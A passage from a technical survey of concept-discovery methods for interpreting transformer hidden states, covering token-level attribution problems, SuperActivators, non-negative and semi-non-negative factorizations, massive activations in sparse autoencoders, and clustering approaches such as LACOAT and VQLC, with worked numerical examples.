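Word frequencies are very uneven. In the Brown Corpus, a million-word sample of American English, "the" makes up nearly 7% of the text, and 135 different words make up half of it. Methods that minimize ‖A − UVᵀ‖² sum the error over all rows, so they favour concepts that occur often.

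Suppose A has 10,000 rows, of which 700 are for "the" and five are about rivers. A concept vector that removes one unit of squared error from each "the" row lowers the total by 700, while one that removes 20 units from each river row lowers it by only 100. If the dictionary has room for one more concept, minimizing the error favors the vector for "the". This may help explain the overlapping proper-noun labels in Interpreto's example with Qwen3-0.6B.

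A researcher could limit the number of rows per word or leave out the most common words. But either choice changes what the dictionary describes, and common words still matter because a generative model has to predict them.

Tokenizers also split many rare words into pieces. "Unfathomable" might become "un", "fathom" and "able", so no single row corresponds to the word, and a list of a concept's top tokens may contain fragments that make little sense alone. Under a causal mask, only the last piece can contain information from all the others, so if we keep just one, the last is a better choice than the first. Poché and colleagues made whole words the default in Interpreto's tools for scoring the importance of input text because word pieces and special tokens can be hard to interpret.

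### The token where a concept fires need not be its cause

People often label a concept by looking at the tokens with the highest coefficients. Labeling a concept from its top image crops works because a crop contains everything that affected its activation. But a token's coefficient may depend on words much earlier in the text, so the token alone can be a poor guide to what the concept represents.

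Lin and colleagues measured how widely this influence is spread. For each SAE feature, they usually took the 32 tokens where it fired most strongly, along with enough preceding text to make 128 tokens in total. Let *u* be the feature's coefficient at the final token and **x**ₜ the starting vector of the token at position *t*. The influence of position *t*, and its share of the total, are

Jₜ = ‖∂u/∂**x**ₜ‖²,  pₜ = Jₜ / Σₛ Jₛ

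The nonlocality of the feature is the entropy of these shares, averaged over the 32 cases:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

If one token has all the influence, H is 0 bits. If four tokens have equal influence and the rest have none, H is 2 bits. The maximum for 128 tokens is 7 bits. In general, 2ᴴ is the number of equally influential tokens that would give the same entropy.

In the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a feature for the name "Robert" had one of the lowest nonlocality scores, with nearly all the influence on it coming from a single token. A feature for words that connect relative clauses scored 3.2 bits, or about nine tokens. A feature for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.0 bits, or 32 tokens, so the token where it fired would show only a small part of the cause. Nonlocality rose with depth until about the middle layers and then levelled off. Researchers often take hidden states from those layers,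 where the highlighted token is a less reliable guide to what made a feature fire than it is near the input.

However, entropy measures how widely the influence is spread, not how far it reaches back. A feature that depended entirely on one word 100 tokens earlier would score zero. The measure also uses gradients, which can miss large effects when attention is saturated.

Wang and colleagues give two sentences that show why the spread of top examples matters for labels. The word "wait" often signals a change of plan in a model's reasoning, but it doesn't in "Please wait by the entrance". "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes a change of plan without using the word. A feature that fires on "wait" could easily get the label "change of plan" if all its top examples came from reasoning text.

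Lin and colleagues tested whether nonlocality can detect such features, using 100 features that fired more often in reasoning than in other text. They inserted each feature's trigger words into unrelated passages and checked whether it still fired. Some features responded to the words alone, while others needed the right context. When one feature of each kind was picked at random, the one that needed context had the higher nonlocality 73% to 84% of the time, depending on the layer and SAE (chance is 50%). Nonlocality is therefore a useful warning sign, but using it to classify individual features would produce many errors.

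A concept can also remain in the hidden states after the words that caused it have passed. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a feature's direction continues beyond the token that activates the feature, and fades more slowly in real documents than in shuffled ones. Removing words to see whether the concept's coefficient falls, as COCKATIEL does, is therefore a safer way to find the cause than looking only at where the coefficient is highest.

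### SuperActivators

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested which tokens best show whether a concept is present in an image or text. Their main experiments used three sets of images with outlined objects or materials (COCO, OpenSurfaces and Pascal) and three sets of texts with labelled passages. The texts were 8,868 school essays, 2,232 reviews of an Apple operating system and 5,427 Reddit comments that express emotions. GPT-4o added neutral text around the emotional comments.

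For each concept, Goldberg and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the vectors of tokens with and without the concept. They scored each token by the dot product of its vector with the resulting concept vector. Many tokens with the concept did not score unusually high. In the OpenSurfaces dataset, even at the best depth, only about 40% of tokens with the concept scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from images without it.

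They then compared several ways of deciding whether the whole image or text contained the concept. The table gives F1 scores for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which accepts both images and text.

| Data | Random token | Last token | Average of token scores | Summary vector | Asking the model | Highest token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
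| Pascal | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Essays | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Software reviews | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Reddit comments | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The highest-scoring token gave the best result on all six datasets. Across other models and kinds of concept vector, including k-means centres, it came first in 47 of 48 comparisons. The last token did about as well as a random one on the texts, even though it can draw on every token before it.

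For images, the summary vector is the classification token. Llama has no such token for text, so Goldberg and colleagues averaged the token vectors and trained a separate concept vector on the averages. Because the dot product is linear, scoring the average with a fixed concept vector gives the same result as averaging the token scores. The summary vector's advantage on text therefore probably comes from training the concept vector on averages. This fits Der and colleagues' finding that a dictionary should match the vectors it describes.

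Goldberg and colleagues call the highest-scoring tokens SuperActivators. Detection usually worked best when only the top 5–10% of the concept's own tokens exceeded the threshold. Fixing this share at 10% beat the best alternative on seven of eight datasets, including two synthetic ones, but did worse on the essays (0.52 against 0.55).

Their explanation involves attention heads that both select tokens by a concept and write the same concept back. If *sᵢ* is the concept score of token *i*, such a head changes it to

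sᵢ + λ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ sⱼ,  where αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(γ sᵢ sⱼ)

Here λ and γ are positive constants. Tokens with high scores attend more to other tokens with high scores, so they gain more. For example, if λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, and eight tokens start at 0, one at 1 and one at 2, then one step widens the gap between 0 and 1 to 1.27 and the gap between 1 and 2 to 1.39. After enough steps, attention would settle on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences would fade, but Goldberg and colleagues argue that real models have too few layers for this. In 80 of their 83 cases, removing the heads that best fitted this description shrank the gap between the highest and typical scores more than removing random heads did.

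The mechanism is plausible, but the best threshold would be high even without it. If 1% of unrelated tokens exceed the threshold and a text has 200 independent tokens, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. Any detector that uses the highest-scoring token therefore needs a high threshold, even if lower-scoring tokens also contain useful information.

The highest token also has an advantage on these datasets because most of the concepts occupy only part of an image or text. An average over tokens may be better for properties of a whole text, such as the incorrectness of the answer in Der and colleagues' example. But this difference doesn't explain every exception. The highest token came first in only one of eight comparisons on a synthetic set of posts, even though the sarcastic passages in them were short, and Goldberg and colleagues don't know why.

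For SAE features, detection worked about equally well at different thresholds, perhaps because SAE training already removes most weak activations. The threshold probably matters more for factorizations, which often give many concepts a small coefficient at every token.

### Do image patches have the same problems?

Vision transformers divide an image into a grid of patches and treat each patch as a token, so comparing them with language models shows which problems come from the architecture and which from text.

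| Problem | BERT-style text classifier | Generative language model | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mixes in context | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early tokens cannot contain later input | No | Yes | No |
| Position affects the vector | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tokens can cut a meaningful unit into pieces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A few identical tokens fill much of the sample | Yes | Yes | Less often, though plain background is common |

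Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, measured context mixing in DINOv2, a family of vision transformers. They fed each model 900 full images and crops of those images, aligned so that the patches contained the same pixels. Halfway through the small standard model, the average cosine distance between a patch's vectors in the full image and the crop was 0.31 for background next to an object and 0.23 for background far from one. In untrained networks, it was 0.01 to 0.02.

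Cropping also changes a patch's position in the grid, so the experiment can't show how much of the change comes from the missing context. When Kumar and Jain compared patches at the same place in the image, background near objects no longer changed more than distant background in the two standard models. It still changed more, by 8% and 20%, in the two models with registers, which are extra tokens that can store information about the whole image. In all four models, though, a vector from a crop is an imperfect substitute for the same patch's vector in the full image.

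Some patches hold very little information about their own pixels. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) studied patches with unusually long vectors in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Earlier research found that such patches tend to lie in plain background and store information about the whole image. When Ro and colleagues shifted the crop by a single patch, the attention on these patches moved by an average of 5.4 patches in one model, compared with 2.5 for ordinary patches. A concept that fires on one of them may be unrelated to that part of the image.

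*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a related problem with SAE concepts in DINOv2. Some concepts that help classify an object fire everywhere except on the object, but only when the object is in the image. Someone who looked only at the highlighted patches would probably label such a concept "background".

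## Can non-negative factorization work on hidden states that contain negative values?

Each row of A may be the hidden state of a single token, an average over a passage, or the hidden state of a classification token. In a transformer, these vectors usually contain negative numbers, which NMF cannot represent. Researchers have dealt with this by changing the model, changing the data, or loosening the constraints on the factorization.

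### Where the negative values come from

After a ReLU, the lowest value a channel can take is zero, which naturally means that the pattern the channel detects is absent. This matches NMF, in which a concept can add to a channel or leave it unchanged, but never subtract from it.

The residual stream can contain negative values because each update to it is a weighted sum whose weights can be positive or negative. Hidden states would therefore have negative entries even if every neuron in the model used ReLU. Zero also has no special meaning in the residual stream, because the coordinates are arbitrary and a rotation would make different entries negative.

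The MLP neurons in BERT and GPT-2 use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that never falls below about −0.17, while the gated neurons in many newer models can take large negative values. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) rule out NMF for transformers because of GELU. This restriction seems too strict for GELU neurons, whose negative values are small, but NMF is a poor fit for the residual stream.

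We could still look for the non-negative U and V whose product comes closest to a matrix with mixed signs, but every negative entry would add at least its own square to the error. The problem is also harder to solve. Gillis and Kumar (2014), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, note that finding even the best single concept is NP-hard for mixed signs, but can be done in polynomial time for a non-negative matrix.

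### Adding a ReLU to the model

COCKATIEL makes the activations non-negative by changing the model. RoBERTa's classification head normally applies tanh, which gives values between −1 and 1. COCKATIEL adds a ReLU and fine-tunes the classifier with it in place, so the final layer learns to use the non-negative values. *ConSim*, a later comparison of concept methods on text classifiers, takes the same approach.

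The extra step takes little work if the researcher was going to fine-tune the classifier anyway, but the concepts then describe the modified classifier. Suppose a company wants to know why its existing classifier flags certain customer emails as complaints. A copy with an added ReLU might be just as accurate but rely on different words. Comparing the two models' predictions would expose only some of these differences, because models can make the same prediction using different words.

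Adding a ReLU would harm a generative model much more. In the middle of the residual stream, it would set every negative entry to zero in the vectors that all later layers use, and the model would need substantial retraining to recover.

### Clipping, shifting and splitting the data

It is easier to leave the model alone and change A. Take three activations with two coordinates each, (2, −1), (4, −2) and (0, 3). The second is exactly twice the first, so a good method should describe them as different amounts of one concept. There are three simple ways to remove the negative entries:

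| Original row | Clipped at zero | Shifted up by 2 | Split by sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (4, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 1) |
| (4, −2) | (4, 0) | (6, 0) | (4, 0, 0, 2) |
| (0, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 5) | (0, 3, 0, 0) |

NMF reconstructs the clipped rows exactly with the concepts (2, 0) and (0, 3), but the squared error against the original rows is 1 + 4 = 5, out of a total squared size of 34. No non-negative U and V can give a smaller error. Clipping also turns both (2, −1) and (2, −50) into (2, 0). For hidden states whose entries are spread evenly around zero, it would discard about half of the squared size of A.

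Shifting keeps all the information but changes the directions of the rows. The first two rows pointed the same way before the shift, but they no longer do after it, when they become (4, 1) and (6, 0). Ding, Li and Jordan (2008), in *Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, tested shifting on a dataset of waveforms by checking how well the factorization recovered known classes. Shifting lowered Semi-NMF's accuracy from 59.0% to 50.3%, almost the same as that of k-means (50.2%).

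Splitting stores the positive and negative parts in separate columns. It works well on these three rows, because NMF finds the concepts (2, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0, 0), and subtracting the last two columns from the first two recovers (2, −1) and (0, 3). It fails when concepts partly cancel. An activation that contains one unit of each concept is (2, 2), which splits into (2, 2, 0, 0), but the two split concepts add up to (2, 3, 0, 1). NMF on split data cannot subtract the 1 from the 3, so it would need a new concept to represent this mixture exactly. Such cancellation is probably common in the residual stream, where every layer adds an update that can be positive or negative.

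### How Semi-NMF works

Semi-NMF keeps U non-negative but lets the concept vectors in V contain negative values. Ding and colleagues arrive at it by relaxing k-means, where cluster centres can contain negative numbers and a row's membership in each cluster is either 0 or 1. Semi-NMF lets a row belong to several clusters at once, with any non-negative amount of membership in each.

Ding and colleagues' algorithm starts from a k-means solution, adds 0.2 to every coefficient so that none is zero, and then alternates between two updates.

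1. **Update the concepts.** With U fixed, set V = AᵀU(UᵀU)⁻¹. This is ordinary least squares, because V has no constraint.
2. **Update the coefficients.** With V fixed, multiply each coefficient by a correction:

Uᵢₖ ← Uᵢₖ · √{ [(AV)⁺ + U(VᵀV)⁻]ᵢₖ / [(AV)⁻ + U(VᵀV)⁺]ᵢₖ }

The superscript + keeps only the positive entries of a matrix, and the superscript − keeps only the absolute values of the negative entries, with all other entries set to zero. Everything under the square root is therefore non-negative, and so is the new coefficient. Terms in the numerator increase the coefficient and terms in the denominator decrease it, so it stops changing when the numerator and denominator are equal.

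In our example, k-means groups the first two rows and puts the third in its own cluster, so U starts with the rows (1.2, 0.2), (1.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 1.2). The first update of V gives roughly **v₁** = (2.57, −1.71) and **v₂** = (−0.43, 2.79). These reconstruct the third row exactly but reconstruct both of the others as (3, −1.5), for a squared error of 2.5. The update of U then changes the first row's coefficients to (1.00, 0.23) and the second's to (1.37, 0.18), so their reconstructions begin to differ. After the next update of V, the error falls to 0.54.

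An exact solution is **v₁** = (2, −1) and **v₂** = (0, 3), with coefficients (1, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The second row is twice the first concept, as we wanted, and the solution keeps the negative entries that clipping erased.

Each update lowers the error or leaves it unchanged, but Gillis and Kumar point out several faults. A coefficient that reaches zero stays zero, because the update only multiplies it. The denominator can also become zero. The method converges much more slowly than coordinate descent, which solves for the coefficients of one concept at a time and replaces negative results with zero.

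### Does Semi-NMF still find parts?

The solution above is not unique. The concepts (1, −1) and (−1, 3) also rebuild all three rows exactly, with coefficients (2.5, 0.5), (5, 1) and (1.5, 1.5). These coefficients are all non-negative, so Semi-NMF's objective does not favor the simpler solution.

In the fire-engine example, NMF could find only one pair of concepts, the wheel (2, 1, 0) and the red paint (0, 1, 2), where the three channels stand for round, shiny and red. Semi-NMF can also use (2, 0.5, −1) and (−1, 0.5, 2), or roughly "round and not red" and "red and not round". The crop that contains only a wheel is then 4/3 of the first concept plus 2/3 of the second. The reconstruction is perfect, but neither concept is a part of a fire engine, and a crop without any red paint has a positive amount of "red and not round".

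NMF has only one solution here because the crops include a pure wheel and a pure patch of paint. Semi-NMF still has many solutions, because the uniqueness guarantee that Barez and colleagues describe requires both U and V to be non-negative.

Gillis and Kumar prove that requiring U to be non-negative restricts the factorization very little by itself. Any factorization with *k* concepts and coefficients of any sign can be turned into a Semi-NMF with *k* + 1 concepts and exactly the same error. To do this, we add a concept equal to minus the sum of the others, so that all the concept vectors sum to zero. Adding the same number to every coefficient in a row of U then leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so we can add enough to make them all non-negative.

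For example, suppose a row is 3**v₁** − 2**v₂**. We add **v₃** = −**v₁** − **v₂** and raise all three coefficients by 2. The row becomes 5**v₁** + 0**v₂** + 2**v₃**, which is still 3**v₁** − 2**v₂**.

It follows that the best Semi-NMF with 20 concepts rebuilds A at least as well as the best unconstrained factorization with 19, so the sign constraint requires at most one extra concept. For most non-negative matrices it requires none, which leads Gillis and Kumar to question whether applying Semi-NMF to non-negative data makes sense. A small example from Ding and colleagues, with seven data points and two concepts, fits this result, as the unconstrained factorization had an error of 0.27940 and Semi-NMF had one of 0.27944.

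A low reconstruction error is almost no evidence that Semi-NMF has found sensible parts. Its solutions are also not usually sparse. In Ding and colleagues' tests on seven datasets, between 82% and almost 100% of the Semi-NMF coefficients were above zero. When Gillis and Kumar construct an optimal solution from an unconstrained one, each concept is usually present in every row of A except one.

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, argue that Semi-NMF retains the interpretability of NMF while allowing negative activations. The sign constraint alone does not justify that claim, but their method, which they apply to MLP activations, also makes each concept vector sparse. It keeps only the largest few entries by absolute size and sets the rest to zero, so that each concept is a small group of neurons. This sparsity probably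 provides much of the interpretability that non-negativity provides in NMF.

Sparse concept vectors make sense for neurons, because each neuron is a real unit of the model. They make less sense for the residual stream, where a vector with few non-zero entries would have many after a rotation. For the residual stream, it is better to make the coefficients sparse, so that each token contains few concepts. One way is to fix the length of every concept vector at 1 and penalize the sum of the coefficients. In our three-row example, the coefficients would then sum to 9.7 for the simple solution and 22.2 for the alternative, so the simple solution would have the lower penalty.

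### Opposite directions

Because its coefficients are non-negative, semi-NMF also needs two concepts to represent a direction and its opposite. If praise lies along **v** and criticism along −**v**, PCA can represent both with one direction and a positive or negative coefficient, while semi-NMF needs a concept for each. Having two concepts can help with interpretation, because the two ends may need different labels, but it takes up more of the dictionary.

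If there are too few concepts, coefficients can grow without limit as the fit improves. Gillis and Kumar give an example with the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) and only two concepts. The concepts (1, 0.01) and (−1, 0.01) rebuild the first two rows almost perfectly. They also rebuild the third, but only with a coefficient of 50 for each, so that their large horizontal parts cancel. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller positive number always reduces the error further and makes the coefficients larger, so no best solution exists. Gillis and Kumar think such cases are unlikely in practice. Still, high coefficients for two nearly opposite concepts may reflect cancellation rather than a strong presence of either.

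Shafran and colleagues had a related problem when they steered models with their concepts. Because some concepts seem to suppress what their label describes, they tried both the concept vector and its negative and kept the better result. This is a reasonable way to search for useful directions, but if the negative works better, the test supports the label for the negative vector, which the factorization never adds.

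### Convex NMF: averages of real activations

Convex NMF limits the concept vectors without requiring them to be non-negative. Each one must be a weighted average of rows of A, with non-negative weights:

V = AᵀW, with W ≥ 0 and U ≥ 0

This rules out the odd solutions above. In the three-row example, no weighted average of the rows can point along (−1, 3), because none of the rows has a negative first entry. In the fire-engine example, no average of the crops can have a negative amount of red. As in NMF, an exact solution must use the wheel and the paint, though their scale can vary.

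Ding and colleagues found that Convex NMF gives much sparser coefficients than Semi-NMF, with 49% to 64% of them above zero. Its concepts also resemble cluster centres. In the example with seven data points, they were 0.08 from the k-means centres, compared with 0.53 for Semi-NMF. Its error was somewhat higher, at 0.309 compared with 0.279.

Kowal and colleagues used Convex NMF to find concepts in video transformers. Their method groups neighbouring positions in space and time that have similar features, averages the features in each group, and factorizes the averages from many videos. In one model, which tracks objects that disappear inside containers, the early layers had concepts for position, the middle layers had concepts for containers and collisions, and the late layers had concepts that followed the hidden object. Their method also ranked concepts better than a version that used random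 crops. This supports their way of grouping positions but does not show that Convex NMF is better than Semi-NMF.

The main weakness of Convex NMF is that a concept cannot be purer than the data. If we had only the two mixed crops, (2, 2, 2) and (4, 3, 2), every concept would be a mixture of wheel and paint. Hidden states are likely to have this problem. The hidden state of a token about rivers also encodes the token's spelling, grammatical role and position. Convex NMF averages over many such tokens, so it keeps whatever they have in common, whereas Semi-NMF can subtract it.

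It also takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm of Ding and colleagues uses the dot product between every pair of rows. For 100,000 tokens, that is 10 billion dot products.

### Non-negative sparse coding in BERT

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, put the restriction on the coefficients instead. Their method, non-negative sparse coding, minimizes

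½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ Σ uᵢₖ, with U ≥ 0

and limits every concept vector to a length of at most 1, for the same reason as in an SAE. Apart from this limit, it is Semi-NMF with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients. The dictionary is typically overcomplete, but unlike an SAE the method has no encoder.

Yun and colleagues applied this to a 12-layer BERT model with 768-dimensional hidden states. They learned one dictionary for all the layers because each layer adds to the output of the one before, so the same concept may appear in several. They also gave common words less weight when updating the dictionary.

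To see where a concept emerges, they averaged its 1,000 largest coefficients at each layer. Some concepts peaked in the early layers and mostly captured the meaning of a single word. For one that responded to "left", the top examples before the first layer mixed several senses, including the direction and the verb. By layer 4, "left" meant "departed" in all the top examples.

A simple classifier that used only this concept's coefficient achieved an F1 score of 96.5% at telling whether "left" was a verb, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. Yun and colleagues call the single concept better, but the gap is only 0.2 points and the comparison favours the concept. They chose one that already responded to "left" and fitted a classifier to that one word, while the fine-tuned model has to label every word. The result is still impressive because the method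 found the concept without labels.

Other concepts peaked later and matched patterns across a phrase or sentence. One responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of its top 200 examples fitted this pattern at layer 4 or layer 6, but 64.5% did at layer 8 and 95.5% at layer 10. A few concepts, including one for repeated passages and one for the opening of a biography, depended on longer stretches of text.

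The researchers also tested a concept they had labelled "consecutive adjectives" by editing one of its top examples, a review that called an album "full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs":

| Change to the sentence | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Different positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| Fewer adjectives | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives, such as "electronic" | 6.2 |
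| Unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

They take this as support for the label. But swapping in neutral adjectives lowered the coefficient more than removing several adjectives did, so the concept may have as much to do with expressing an opinion as with listing adjectives. The test also doesn't show whether BERT uses the concept to make predictions.

### A few very large values

Even with the right sign constraints, a factorization can fail because some entries of A are far larger than the rest. Transformers often produce massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, such as the first token of a text. These activations seem to give attention heads a token to attend to when nothing else is relevant.

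Squared error magnifies large entries. Suppose A has 1,000 tokens and 1,000 coordinates, and every entry has a size of 1. The squared entries add up to one million. If we change a single entry to 1,000, its square is also one million, so a factorization that rebuilt only this entry and set the others to zero would account for half of the total. With ten such entries, rebuilding only those ten would account for 91%. Rebuilding one of them 10% too low would add as much squared error as setting ten ordinary tokens to zero.

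In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the effect on SAEs in ten language models. In the middle layers, the first principal component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that component unexplained.

The SAEs also reconstructed the dominant direction differently each time. Delisle and Tan trained several Top-k SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different random seeds, and ranked the concepts by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the 50 most important concepts had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 concepts picked at random.

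Their explanation is that a combination of several concepts can rebuild one direction. Let **v** be a unit vector in the dominant direction, and take two unit concept vectors that lie 80 degrees to either side of it. Adding about 2.9 times each concept vector gives **v**, because their components perpendicular to **v** cancel. Another run can choose a different pair that rebuilds **v** equally well. If we remove only one of the two concepts, the other's perpendicular component no longer cancels, and the squared error is about eight times as large as if we had removed both. A deletion test would therefore rate each concept as extremely important, even though both are mostly perpendicular to **v**.

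A penalty on the sum of the coefficients discourages this, because a single concept along **v** needs a coefficient of 1 instead of 5.8. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to the Top-k SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 concepts that reappeared in another run rose from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error.

Much of this should also apply to factorizations. The misleading reconstruction score comes from the squared error, which NMF, Semi-NMF and Convex NMF all minimize. The argument about cancelling concepts requires only non-negative coefficients and concept vectors of any sign, so it applies to plain Semi-NMF. Non-negative sparse coding should be less prone to cancellation because it includes a sparsity penalty. NMF with non-negative concept vectors should also be less prone to it, because the vectors have no negative entries to cancel positive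 ones.

The exact figures probably don't carry over to Semi-NMF. The SAEs had thousands of concepts and typically used dozens of them to rebuild the dominant direction, but a Semi-NMF with 20 concepts can't use that many. It might use one concept for the dominant direction or mix a little of that direction into all 20. Mixing it in would make the concepts harder to interpret, because every concept would partly describe the same few tokens.

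A simple precaution is to leave out the first token of each text. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share remained at 99.7%. Delisle and Tan's more general solution is to subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction, learn the dictionary from what remains, and add the component back before running the rest of the model. This raised the share of reproducible top concepts to at least 73% in every affected model, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it cut the error outside the dominant direction by a third. The same step would work before Semi-NMF but not before ordinary NMF, because subtracting a direction usually creates negative entries, even in activations that had none.

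## Does clustering token vectors give usable concepts?

Clustering is simpler than factorization and works with negative values, because the average of several hidden states is a sensible cluster centre whatever the signs of its entries. ACE clusters image segments. The equivalent for text is to run k-means on token vectors and treat each cluster as a candidate concept. But k-means assigns each token to exactly one cluster, even though a token usually has several properties.

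### When two properties cross

In "We loved the desserts", the hidden state for "desserts" may encode a plural noun, the topic of food and a tone of praise. A single cluster has to represent all three at once.

A case with two properties shows the cost. Suppose the hidden states have two coordinates, and four tokens give these values:

| Token | Plural | Food |
|---|---|---|
| chair | 0 | 0 |
| chairs | 4 | 0 |
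| apple | 0 | 2 |
| apples | 4 | 2 |

Two concept vectors, (4, 0) for "plural" and (0, 2) for "food", rebuild all four rows exactly, with "apples" as their sum. With two clusters, the best k-means solution groups "chair" with "apple" and "chairs" with "apples", for a squared error of 4. It separates plurals from singulars but loses the food distinction completely, because the plural accounts for more of the variation. A third cluster splits one of the pairs and lowers the error to 2. If it splits the plurals, for example, the clusters separate "apples" from "chairs" but not "apple" from "chair". Zero error requires four clusters, each containing one word, so no cluster represents "food" in general.

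As the number of properties grows, the number of clusters needed grows much faster than the number of directions. If a layer distinguishes five grammatical roles, 20 topics and three kinds of sentiment, 28 directions are enough to describe a token, but k-means may need 300 clusters, with tokens about food, one of the topics, split across 15 of them. Many combinations are rare in real text, so the number of clusters needed is probably lower.

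The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) treats a sparse dictionary as a mixture of a very large number of subspaces, one for each set of concepts that can be active together. A dictionary of 20 concepts, any three of which can be active together, has 1,140 such sets.

### Hierarchical clustering in BERT

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, by Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), is the best-known early attempt to cluster token vectors. They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every token in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variance. They stopped at 1,000 clusters for each layer of a 12-layer BERT model.

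The method compares every pair of tokens, so its memory use grows with the square of their number, reaching about 400 GB for 200,000 vectors. Dalvi and colleagues therefore reduced the roughly five million tokens in 250,000 news sentences to about 210,000 by dropping grammatical words such as "the", words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. This filtering also affected the results. The average cluster has 210 tokens and no word can appear more than ten times, so a cluster of that size must contain at least 21 different words. Without the ten-occurrence limit, many clusters might have contained only uses of one common word.

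Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the last layer and found 243 of them (87%) meaningful. They also judged that 142 of 187 clusters would still be meaningful if merged with their nearest neighbour in the tree. Some distinctions were finer than standard linguistic categories. For example, one cluster held decimals used as percentages, and its neighbour held decimals used for sums of money. Another cluster grouped "housekeeper" and "nanny" with "moms" and "granny", and included "housekeeping" from a sentence about welfare staff that did not indicate anyone's gender.

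The crossing problem also appears in real data, where many clusters needed more than one label, such as a type of name plus the capital letter that all the names share. A tree of clusters helps only partly, because it has to nest one property inside another. In the example above, hierarchical clustering would first join "chair" with "apple" and "chairs" with "apples". Plurals would then have their own branch, but food would be split between two branches that meet only at the top.

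To compare layers, Dalvi and colleagues used automatic labels instead of human ones. They counted a cluster as a match if at least 90% of its tokens had the same label.

| Kind of group | Where clusters matched it most |
|---|---|
| Shared letter sequences | Starting vectors, then a steady fall |
| Shared suffixes | Lower middle layers |
| Word meanings, from two dictionaries | Starting vectors and lower layers |
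| Parts of speech and other grammatical categories | Middle and upper layers |
| Capitalization | Upper layers |
| First word of a sentence | Last layers only |

The row for word meanings doesn't fit well with the paper's summary that lower layers learn shallow features of words and higher layers learn semantic relations. The labels may explain part of the pattern. The two dictionaries give a word the same labels in every sentence, which suits the starting vectors because they don't yet depend on the surrounding words. The grammatical labels came from classifiers that read the whole sentence. In the last layer, parts of speech matched 30% of the clusters and capitalization matched 23%, while most other categories matched under 10%.

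Dalvi and colleagues did not test whether BERT uses any of these clusters. They found that assigning new tokens to the nearest cluster centre was inaccurate because the clusters were irregular in shape. A trained classifier did better, with a precision of 75%.

### From clusters to explanations

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) explains individual predictions with the same clustering. Its method, LACOAT, uses integrated gradients to find the tokens that matter most to a prediction, then shows the user the clusters those tokens belong to. Four evaluators compared its explanations with those of COCKATIEL and with plain integrated gradients. Each evaluator rated LACOAT at least as good as both alternatives on between 72% and 87% of the examples, including ties.

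Yu and colleagues tested whether the model relies on a cluster by subtracting the cluster's average vector from the classification token's last hidden state. On film reviews, this changed 44% of RoBERTa's predictions, compared with 0.14% for random vectors of the same length. The effect is clearly causal, but we can learn little from it about individual clusters, because 95% of the clusters in the last layer of this classifier came almost entirely from reviews of one class. Subtracting the average of nearly any positive cluster should make a review look less positive, whatever else the cluster's members have in common.

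Memory remained the main obstacle. LACOAT could not easily handle a million tokens, even with at most 20 occurrences of each word. In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) compared less resource-intensive algorithms and extended the approach to larger language models and to phrases. According to Yu and colleagues, k-means was a viable substitute, though it assumes that clusters are roughly spherical.

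### Learning a codebook

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) introduces VQLC, a replacement for LACOAT's clustering step. VQLC still assigns one concept to each token, but it learns a new space for the clustering. Xuemin Yu and Hassan Sajjad helped develop VQLC after working on LACOAT.

A small encoder network first maps each hidden state **a** to a new vector. VQLC then finds the closest of 400 stored vectors, called codes, and a decoder tries to rebuild **a** from that code alone. If **e** is the chosen code, training minimizes

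‖**a** − dec(**e**)‖² + 0.25 ‖enc(**a**) − **e**‖²

The second term keeps the encoder's output close to its code. Each code moves gradually towards the average of the outputs assigned to it, like a k-means centre. Codes that go unused for 100 training steps restart at a badly fitted token. After training, each code's concept vector is the average of the encoder outputs assigned to it.

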